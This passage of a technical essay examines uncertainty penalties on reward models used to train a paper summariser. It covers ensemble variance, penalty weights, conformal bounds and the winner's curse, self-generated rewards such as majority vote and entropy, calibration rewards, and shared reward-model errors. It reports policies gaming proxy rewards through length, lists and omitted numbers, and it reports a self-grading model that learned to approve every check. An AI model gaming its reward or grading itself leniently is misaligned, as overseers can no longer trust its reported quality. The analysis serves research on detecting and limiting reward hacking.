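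With five models, the variance estimate is less than half its correct value for about 26% of equally doubtful outputs, and less than a quarter for 9%. These low estimates matter most because optimisation favours the outputs that receive them. If a hundred overrated summaries are equally doubtful, the five models will nearly agree on about nine of them by chance, and those nine will largely escape the penalty. In training, the same five models score every output, so a policy can learn which kinds of summary they happen to agree on.

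Even so, Coste and colleagues found no gain from adding a fourth or fifth member to the ensemble. Going from three members to five only reduces the relative error from 100% to 71%, which may be too little to affect the results noticeably. Adding members can also change the scale of u. Lu and colleagues found that measures based on a maximum, such as the largest gap between two members, grow with the size of the ensemble, so λ has to change too. The standard deviation was much more stable.

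### Taking the weight from theory or from a sweep

The easiest way to choose λ is to calculate it. If u is the variance and the reward's uncertainty is normally distributed, the robust-optimisation argument gives λ = 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1. This formula requires the variance to be correct in absolute terms. If the reward models differ from one another only half as much as they differ from the truth, the variance and the penalty are both a quarter of what they should be. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may work partly because it compensates for such errors. An audit can correct the scale directly. If the squared errors in the predicted rewards of audited summaries average 4 and the ensemble's variance averages 1, the laboratory can multiply the variance by 4 before using the formula.

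The usual alternative is a sweep: training a policy with each of several penalty weights λ and keeping the best. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, report a sweep for a reward model that gives each output a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. With λ = 0, training went much as it does with an ordinary reward model. Training worked best with λ = 10, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

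At λ = 10, the policy improved for 960 steps, compared with 640 with an ordinary reward model. At its best, it beat answers by the language model GPT-4o 54.7% of the time, as judged by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. The corresponding rates were 49.1% with the ordinary reward model and 50.3% with the best of three ensemble methods.

The value 10 means little outside this system, because u has its own scale there. It measures how much an output's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent outputs, on average. For two normal distributions the overlap is

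√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The penalty can therefore be at most 10 points when λ = 10 and 50 points when λ = 50. Since a gap of one point already reflects a clear preference, a 50-point penalty can easily drown out the reward.

With this overlap measure, an output's penalty can also fall when its score rises, even if the reward model is no more certain. Suppose λ = 10, every output has σ = 1, and all but one have a mean of 0. Raising the remaining output's mean from 0 to 4 lowers its u from 1 to 0.14, which cuts its penalty by 8.6 points. If the high score is a mistake, the smaller penalty favors that output even more. Nevertheless, the overlap worked better as a penalty than σ itself in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

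The best weight also varies a lot between tasks. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on twelve robot datasets and found weights from 0.21 to 39. Among the six datasets where the ensemble's standard deviation was the best measure of uncertainty, the weights ranged from 1 to 37, although other settings varied too. MOPO, the earlier method they were improving, had been tested only with weights of 1 and 5.

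They also tried adjusting λ automatically during training to meet the same fixed constraint on every dataset. This gave an average score of 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO, whose settings were chosen separately for each robot and dataset. A full search for each dataset reached 65.2. They consider the shared constraint the most realistic option for real problems, where nobody can measure the success of every candidate.

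### The missing validation score

Sweeping over penalty weights requires a way to tell which policy is best. Sun and colleagues could use a judge model, but the summariser's laboratory has only the proxy reward, which will usually be highest at λ = 0. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) write in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* that offline reinforcement learning also has "no natural validation criterion". They trained treatment policies for intensive care with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1 and chose the one that scored highest on a statistical estimate from recorded data.

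According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers in the field avoid the issue by reporting results for the best settings. Researchers usually find these settings by running each policy in the real environment. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises this practice for breaking the rule that learning should use only recorded data. It also found that results depended heavily on the settings, but that a careful procedure could rank policies reliably from recorded data alone.

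That is encouraging, but the procedure has to estimate each policy's value, and the estimator has its own settings. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation and propose a selection method without such settings. Recorded data in these problems also include real rewards. The summariser's closest equivalent would be a second reward model trained on the same readers' judgements, and it could share the first model's mistakes.

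The best weight may also change during training. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train their ensemble and policy together, so the ensemble's disagreement is unreliable at first. They keep the uncertainty penalty small and add a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, weakening this term as training goes on. A language model's reward models usually finish training before the policy starts. Their disagreement is probably most informative early on, while outputs still resemble the labelled ones, so removing the KL penalty later in training would be riskier for language models.

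### Setting the weight from audited outputs

Conformal prediction is a method that uses the ranks of past errors to set a bound with a stated error rate. It can supply λ from a small audit. Suppose experts audit 19 of the policy's summaries, each of a different paper, and the laboratory calculates (r̂ − r)/u for each one. A summary with a proxy reward of 8.0, an uncertainty of 1.0 and a true reward of 6.2 has a ratio of 1.8. Here are 19 made-up ratios in order:

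−1.9, −1.4, −1.1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, **1.8**, 2.6

The laboratory takes the 18th, so λ = 1.8. If a new summary comes from the same distribution as the audited ones, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 ratios. It exceeds the 18th audited ratio only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20. So with 90% probability the ratio is at most λ, which means that

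r ≥ r̂ − λu.

The penalised score is then a lower bound on the true reward. The argument does not require normal errors or a good u, though a bad u makes the bound less useful. Pan and colleagues prove the general rule. For n audits and an error rate α, it rounds (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number and takes the ratio with that rank, counting from the smallest. For 95% coverage, the laboratory needs at least 19 audits, and with exactly 19 the rule takes the largest ratio. For 99% coverage, the laboratory needs at least 99.

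More coverage can lead to worse choices. In the first section's example, the fuller summary B scores 6.2 and the paraphrase A scores 6.1 at λ = 1.8. At λ = 2.6, the value for 95% coverage, A scores 5.7 and B scores 5.4. One badly overrated summary in the audit is therefore enough to change which summary the staff get.

The 90% is also an average over possible audits and over kinds of output. With 19 audited outputs, the true coverage falls below 80% in about 8% of audits. If 5% of summaries are full of equations, the bound could hold for only 33% of those and 93% of the rest, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

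### Why optimisation breaks the bound

The argument for 90% coverage is valid only if nothing about the new summary makes a high ratio more likely, and choosing the summary for its high penalised score violates that condition. Suppose the policy writes ten equally good summaries of a paper and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest r̂ − λu. If the bound fails for any of the ten, it will fail for the one the laboratory keeps, because only summaries for which it fails have penalised scores above the true reward they all share. The bound therefore holds for the chosen summary only if it holds for all ten, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With a hundred summaries, the probability is less than 0.01%. Differences in quality would weaken the effect, since a summary could also win by being better.

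Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains that ordinary intervals for selected winners usually cover the truth less often than stated, and that the winners often do worse in later use than their estimates suggest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to correct for this by calculating the bound from selected cases only. The laboratory could run best-of-10 on 19 papers, audit the 19 winners and calculate the bound from their ratios. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops methods for achieving coverage on selected cases under more general selection rules.

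But the laboratory must not use the new λ to select summaries. Suppose it selects with λ = 1.8, audits the selected summaries and finds that a 90% bound for them requires λ = 3.5. If it starts selecting with 3.5, it will choose different summaries, and the audit will not apply to them. It can safely keep selecting with 1.8 and use 3.5 only to state how good the selected summaries are likely to be.

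Training is a harder case because it changes which summaries the policy writes. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the simplest such bound, coverage falls by at most this distance. For best-of-10, the distance is about 0.70, so the bound guarantees only 20% coverage. A long training run can easily bring the distance close to 1, where the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

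In *C-GRPO*'s experiments, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum when a model calibrated on school mathematics answered much harder science questions. But changing the questions is a milder test than searching for answers that the score overrates.

Another approach is to reweight the old audits. If the trained policy writes a certain kind of summary three times as often as before, audits of such summaries count three times as much. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, recalculate these weights at every training step. They describe each answer by a few features that a judge model extracts and assume that the link between those features and the true reward stays the same. Overoptimisation can break this assumption, because the policy may learn to produce the features that usually accompany good answers without making the answers good.

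In a toy task where Lee and colleagues knew the true rewards, their intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time on average over training, against a target of 90%. But using the lower end of each interval as the reward, which is a conformal uncertainty penalty, did not clearly improve the policy. With GRPO, the policy picked the best candidate 27.6% of the time when trained on the lower end and 24.0% when trained on the middle of the interval. With Dr. GRPO, the figures were 30.3% and 31.8%. These differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs of each method.

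### What repeated audits cost

Auditing fresh outputs restores the guarantee, as long as the policy stays fixed afterwards. If an audit takes two hours, 19 audits take 38 hours of expert time. Repeating this at ten points during training takes 190 audits and 380 hours, and 99% coverage would require 990 audits. Doing the ten rounds at 90% coverage for each of four penalty weights would take 760 audits. Each intermediate round also becomes outdated as training continues, so only the last round applies to the policy that the staff will use.

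The laboratory could save most of this by auditing only finished policies, but choosing between them reintroduces the winner's curse. Suppose it trains five equally good policies, audits 19 summaries from each and keeps the policy with the best average. If true quality varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average will be too high by about 0.27 points. An unbiased estimate requires another 19 audits of the winner. Audits will also miss problems in any blind spots that the experts share with the readers who trained the reward model, which is a reason to add a second, independent measure of quality.

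*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable level of risk, such as false claims in at most 6% of summaries, instead of a penalty weight. The method then limits how much more likely any output can be under the new policy than under a policy already known to be safe. If 3% of the safe policy's summaries contain false claims, a limit of 2 means the new policy can make each output at most twice as likely, so its rate cannot exceed 6%. Audits of the safe policy's outputs can often justify a higher limit, because the laboratory knows exactly how the two policies' probabilities differ. The method tries limits from cautious to aggressive and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level.

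A limit of 2 gives an attractive guarantee, but it also keeps the KL divergence below 0.7, far below the roughly 100 at which ordinary training peaked in Ono and colleagues' experiment. Limits this strict would rule out most of what training usually achieves, and looser limits require audits that include the rare outputs the new policy favours.

### The price of error in each direction

If λ is too low, the policy overoptimises and can end up worse than the reference policy. If λ is too high, the laboratory misses out on some improvement. In the earlier toy model of training, the true reward is 1 with the right weight, 0.29 with ten times that weight, and −1.25 with no penalty, so too much caution seems less harmful than too little.

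But a stronger penalty can move the policy further from the reference policy, contrary to what the toy model assumes. With the three summaries and β = 1, raising λ to 10 makes the policy write paraphrase A 98% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then 1.0, more than twice what it is without a penalty. A very large λ makes the policy strongly favor the output with the lowest u, and if that is a bland or empty summary, the result can be worse than no training.

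However, moderate caution can improve results. When Prinster and colleagues used their method to design biological molecules, some risk control helped because the policy wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not work.

The laboratory would also notice a λ that is far too high more easily than one that is too low. When λ is far too high, the proxy reward hardly rises and the summaries start to look alike, which anyone can see without reading the papers. When λ is too low, the proxy reward rises and the summaries may look better than before, so only an audit reveals the problem. This favours starting with a weight that is probably too high and lowering it only while audits of fresh summaries keep showing improvement.

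## Can a model use its own confidence in place of a check?

Using a policy's own confidence to decide which outputs to reinforce takes less expert time than auditing them, and it often helps early in training on problems with short answers. It differs from conservative learning, although papers on both subjects use the language of penalising or reducing uncertainty, because it speeds the policy towards outputs it already prefers instead of holding it back from outputs whose scores may be wrong.

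### Two formulas with a minus sign

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a language model for low entropy. Entropy, H, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is 0.69 when two words are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has 99%. For an output of T words, the two training objectives are:

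- confidence reward: maximise E[ −(1/T) Σ H(next word) ]
- uncertainty penalty: maximise E[ r̂(x, y) − λu(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

H measures how uncertain the policy is about a summary, while u measures how uncertain the score is, for example by how much separate reward models disagree. Training can lower H by making the policy more certain of a summary, whether or not the summary is accurate. Because the reward models stay fixed, training can lower u only by getting the policy to write a different summary.

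The first formula also contains no r̂, so no term in it measures quality. It works only if confident outputs tend to be correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point and warns that optimisation can break the correlation between confidence and correctness.

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and that the reward models score both equally and are equally unsure of both. The penalised objective then leaves the policy at 60/40, because both answers get the same penalised reward. Rewarding whichever answer is more common instead pushes the wrong one towards 100%.

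The contrast is weaker when u measures how typical an output is, as Yu and colleagues' estimator mostly did, because with a very large λ the penalty also favours whatever the model usually writes.

### Training on self-generated rewards

The most common self-generated reward is a majority vote. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so, as Prabhudesai and colleagues note, it does not work for long free-form responses, whereas entropy can be computed for any text.

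The entropy reward raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11% to 27% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Rewarding only the correct answer format raised it to 16%, so formatting explains part of the gain. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with the entropy reward, to 55.9% with majority voting and to 52.8% with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the model's confidence, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on it. For four of the five benchmarks, training used the test questions themselves, but not the answers.

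Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when most of the majority answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right early in training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten attempts give 12 three times, 15 once and six other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get zero reward. This advantage disappears as the policy becomes more consistent, because more of its attempts share the same mistake.

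### How a 60% preference grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards sharpen the distribution the model starts with. For majority voting with a KL penalty, the best response to one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If p is the probability of that answer, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

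Take the policy that gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, set β = 1, and assume that each vote uses enough samples for the wrong answer to win.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The average self-generated reward equals the share of answers that match the majority, so it rises from 0.6 to nearly 1 while accuracy falls to almost zero. If the initial 60% majority had been right, the same training would have produced an almost perfect policy.

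Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The calculation also applies each round's KL penalty relative to the previous round's policy. If the penalty were always relative to the original model, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 80% with β = 1, but would still reach 99.997% with β = 0.1.

With few samples, the right answer sometimes wins the vote, but this does not reverse the trend. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push on the log-odds of an answer when each vote uses three samples:

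p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6, the right answer wins 35% of the votes, but the average push is still 0.048 towards the wrong answer. A verifier that rewarded only the right answer would produce a push of 0.24 towards the right answer, five times as large.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested five self-generated rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or exceeded training with the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the self-generated reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

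The methods failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. A summariser trained on entropy would have the same incentive. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a reward that compares the model's word probabilities with a uniform distribution.

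Results on single problems support the sharpening argument. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

How long training lasts before it collapses depends on how well the starting model's confidence matches correctness, which He and colleagues call the model prior. A Qwen model that had already learned from worked examples kept its reward accuracy above 80%, while a related base model fell to nearly zero by step 200. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the collapse step as an efficient way to test a starting model without true answers. But they define collapse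 as reward accuracy below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires true answers, so the summariser's laboratory could not run the test as defined.

### Why small datasets are an exception

Training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers but still improved on two separate competition benchmarks. They suggest that a small dataset changes the policy only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

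Ding's more specific explanation is that problems share the network's parameters, so training on all of them together strengthens any small bias towards one answer, such as a preferred number. Meanwhile, the model becomes more confident in its answer to each problem. Once it has settled on different answers to different problems, the shared bias can no longer change them. With a fixed batch size, each problem comes up less often when there are more of them. In He and colleagues' runs, each problem came up 600 times in a set of 32, but only about 38 times in a set of 512. Problems in the larger set therefore stay undecided for longer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow.

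In Ding's simplest model, the bias grows while the probabilities of the two answers lie between 21% and 79%, a range that includes a 60% preference. A model that starts out more than 79% confident in one answer does not collapse, whatever the number of problems. Doubling the strength of the connection between problems cuts the number of problems needed for collapse to about a quarter.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and removing the shared direction from it prevented this collapse entirely. But the theory's predictions for the network were poorly calibrated and underestimated collapse, partly because training changed how strongly the problems affected one another. A number of problems that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. Avoiding collapse doesn't make the answers correct, since the model can still settle on a wrong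 answer to each problem separately.

### When wrong labels cancel

The two-answer calculation treats each problem in isolation, but Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training doesn't work that way. Each update adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems, and in their measurements a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in its output. The effect of the wrong labels in a batch therefore depends on whether they push in a common direction. Sixty-four errors of size 1 add up to a push of 64 if they all point the same way, but only 8 if their directions are unrelated.

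One study compared updates from majority votes with updates from true answers on five models, using the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for the noise from sampling the problems, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

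To separate the number of errors from their structure, the researchers deliberately corrupted correct rewards on one model. The table gives the resulting cosines.

| Share of rewards changed | At random | By a shared rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. Random changes to the rewards only shrink the expected update. If a fraction ε of the rewards flips, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Changes that follow a shared rule eventually reverse the update. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 86% to below 1%.

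This account applies best to short runs on varied, fresh problems, with labels from the current policy and mistakes specific to each problem. The sharpening account applies when training keeps returning to the same problems, runs long enough, or starts from mistakes that many problems share. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, and errors from successive steps already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%.

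Their advice to use varied problems is also consistent with the small-dataset exception. A large batch helps wrong labels cancel within one update. The exception concerns a shared bias that grows over many updates and has more time to do so when the dataset is large. In Ding's model, batch size has only a weak effect on collapse.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, show that wrong labels do harm training over longer runs. The accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before performance collapsed, and leaving out the wrong labels stabilised training. Correcting a limited number of labels also helped when the researchers chose the ones that distorted the update most, but random corrections did not prevent collapse. Their practical method predicts which samples to get true answers for. With true answers for 20% of the samples, it substantially narrowed the gap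 to full supervision.

If the summariser were trained on 5,000 papers and each judgement took two hours, judging 20% of the papers (1,000) once each would take 2,000 hours. The summariser is also likely to repeat mistakes across papers, such as omitting limitations, and agreement between summaries would reinforce them.

Letting the policy grade its own summaries would not avoid the problem. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses and check them against a list of requirements. The model learned to answer "yes" to almost every check. Its reward rose, but its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Preventing this required labelled examples for the grader and a penalty for approving everything. A separate grader improved the IFEval score by up to 11.1 points.

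### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model's stated confidence is more useful if training rewards it for being accurate instead of high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

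c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore scores best on average by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating a confidence of q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

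Other scoring rules can fail this last test. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.07 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

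| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking a model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

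A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always gives 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error. With RLCR, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. An uncertainty penalty needs confidence to rank answers in this way, because deducting the same amount from every output doesn't change which ones score higher.

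Both terms of the reward depend on knowing the correct answer during training. Replacing that answer with a majority vote would bring back the original problem. In the two-answer case, the policy would learn to give the wrong answer with full confidence, which would earn the maximum reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each, but it still trains against known correct answers.

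RLCR can therefore help on uncheckable tasks only if a model learns to judge its confidence on checkable ones and the skill carries over. Some of it carried over to the six other datasets, but all six consist of questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues say that calibration error on new kinds of task is often still high, and that the model may be highly confident in several contradictory answers. The laboratory could train the summariser on factual questions about papers, have it state its confidence in each claim in a summary, and compare those numbers with the audit set. But they would not reveal a limitation that the summary omits.

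### Making "I don't know" worth the right amount

A model can also decline to answer. Zeng and colleagues designed their method, UCPO, to avoid the two extremes that a fixed reward for admitting uncertainty had produced under GRPO, constant abstention and almost none. It changes the calculation in three steps:

1. It compares right and wrong answers only with one another, so admissions of uncertainty do not affect their advantages.
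2. It gives each admission the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ.
3. It recalculates γ for every group from the shares of right, wrong and uncertain answers, P_r, P_w and P_u:

γ = (1 − P_u) · P_w/(P_u + P_w) − P_u · P_r/(P_r + P_w).

The first term rewards admitting uncertainty when the model makes many mistakes. The second penalises it when the model already admits uncertainty often and its definite answers are usually right. When almost no answers in a group admit uncertainty, γ is close to 1, so admitting it always earns a reward at first. As such answers become more common, γ falls and then turns negative. If half of the definite answers are right, it turns negative when 44% of all answers admit uncertainty. The threshold is 72% if one in ten definite answers is right and 22% if nine in ten are. Always admitting uncertainty is therefore never the best strategy, but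 sometimes admitting it earns a reward even on questions that the model usually gets right.

On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with UCPO declined to answer 39% of the time. It got 28.5% of its definite answers right, compared with 20.1% with ordinary GRPO. Without the changing factor γ, the model declined about 80% of the time.

A model can raise this share by avoiding hard questions, so Zeng and colleagues also checked which questions a Qwen model declined. A version trained with ordinary GRPO got 46% of those right, compared with 73% of all questions. The declined questions were therefore harder than average, but the model might have answered nearly half of them correctly. On questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, the model trained with UCPO declined 61% of the time, while the one trained with ordinary GRPO never did.

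UCPO also needs labels for which answers are right, and it skips groups that do not contain both a right and a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model could supply these labels in open-ended tasks. But then an inflated score would also lower the reward for admitting uncertainty. Suppose that in a group of eight summaries, two are good, three are bad and three admit uncertainty. Then γ is 0.16, and admitting uncertainty earns a reward. If the reward model scores two of the bad summaries as good, γ becomes −0.14, and training discourages the summariser from admitting uncertainty on the papers where the reward model is wrong.

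## Which errors can an uncertainty penalty not see?

A penalty based on disagreement between reward models does not respond to a shared error, one that all the models make. If five reward models all learned from the same readers to overrate confident summaries, u would be small for such summaries and the penalty would barely lower their inflated scores. Summary D, in the section on guarantees, was such a case, with a proxy reward of 12, an uncertainty of 0.5 and a true reward of 4.

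Penalties based on familiarity have a similar gap, since a summary that omits the study's main limitation can be entirely typical.

### Patterns that fooled every reward model

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration of shared error in reward-model ensembles. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without contradicting them.

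On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

An ensemble of differently pretrained reward models should therefore catch more errors, and it did. When best-of-N chose summaries of Reddit posts by the mean score of five such models, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. They won 87.3% of the time with five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, which is an uncertainty penalty with λ = 1. This usually did no better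 than the mean alone, though it had a slight advantage on Reddit posts with the smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning then exposed what the differently pretrained models had in common:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the post.
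- The article summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary without numbers cannot get one wrong.

Training against individual members produced the same patterns. The ensemble runs used the mean or something close to it, so they don't directly test a large penalty. But if every member rewards long summaries, a penalty based on their disagreement will have little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

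A distance-based estimate, such as Miao and colleagues', might catch a summary twice the usual length. I expect it to do less about the lists, because any one list is an ordinary answer and the fault is how often the policy writes them.

The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of testing an ensemble with a judge trained on the same preferences. Measured overoptimisation was lower when the judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on those preferences than when it was a version of PaLM 2 that had never been exposed to them. If the judge shares the ensemble's errors, it gives high scores to outputs that contain them.

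### Why the warning fades as the risk rises

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error averaging removes and how much disagreement reveals. In the simplest version of their model, reward model j gives an output the score

q + c + dⱼ,

where q is the true quality, c is the error that all the models share, and dⱼ is model j's own error. Suppose there are J models, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each dⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

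Averaging the scores leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by J:

variance of the mean's error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. The shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it drops out:

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities always add up to σ². If the errors become more correlated while each model stays as accurate as before, the risk therefore grows by exactly as much as the warning shrinks. For five models with σ² = 1:

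| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement, best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.4 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the error variance by half and cuts the disagreement by four fifths. A laboratory that measured only the disagreement would think its ensemble had improved.

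The last column limits how far the selected output's score can exceed its true quality on average. With K outputs to choose from and an error variance of v for the mean, Afrin and Shihab prove that this overstatement is at most

√(2v log K),

if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If all 512 outputs are equally good and the errors are normal and independent between outputs, the actual overstatement is about 2.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.9 at ρ = 0.9. Adding reward models hardly helps. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would lower the bound only from 2.7 to 2.5. The bound also assumes that v still describes the errors of the outputs being searched, which may not hold for a policy that training has adapted to the ensemble.

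In this model of the errors, if they are normal and equally large for every output, the models' disagreement about an output is statistically independent of the mean's error, so subtracting it only adds noise. The penalty can help only if some outputs are more error-prone than others and both parts of the error tend to be large for the same outputs. That is plausible for summaries full of equations, which no reader has judged, but much less so for confident summaries, where the models have plenty of data and all learn the same bias from it.

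Afrin and Shihab also used five real reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised the success rate from 10.0% to 10.8%, or one more problem. The test was weak because the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

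### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose the five reward models give summary D scores of 11.3, 11.7, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.7. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | True quality | Errors of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| D is excellent | 12 | −0.7, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.7 |
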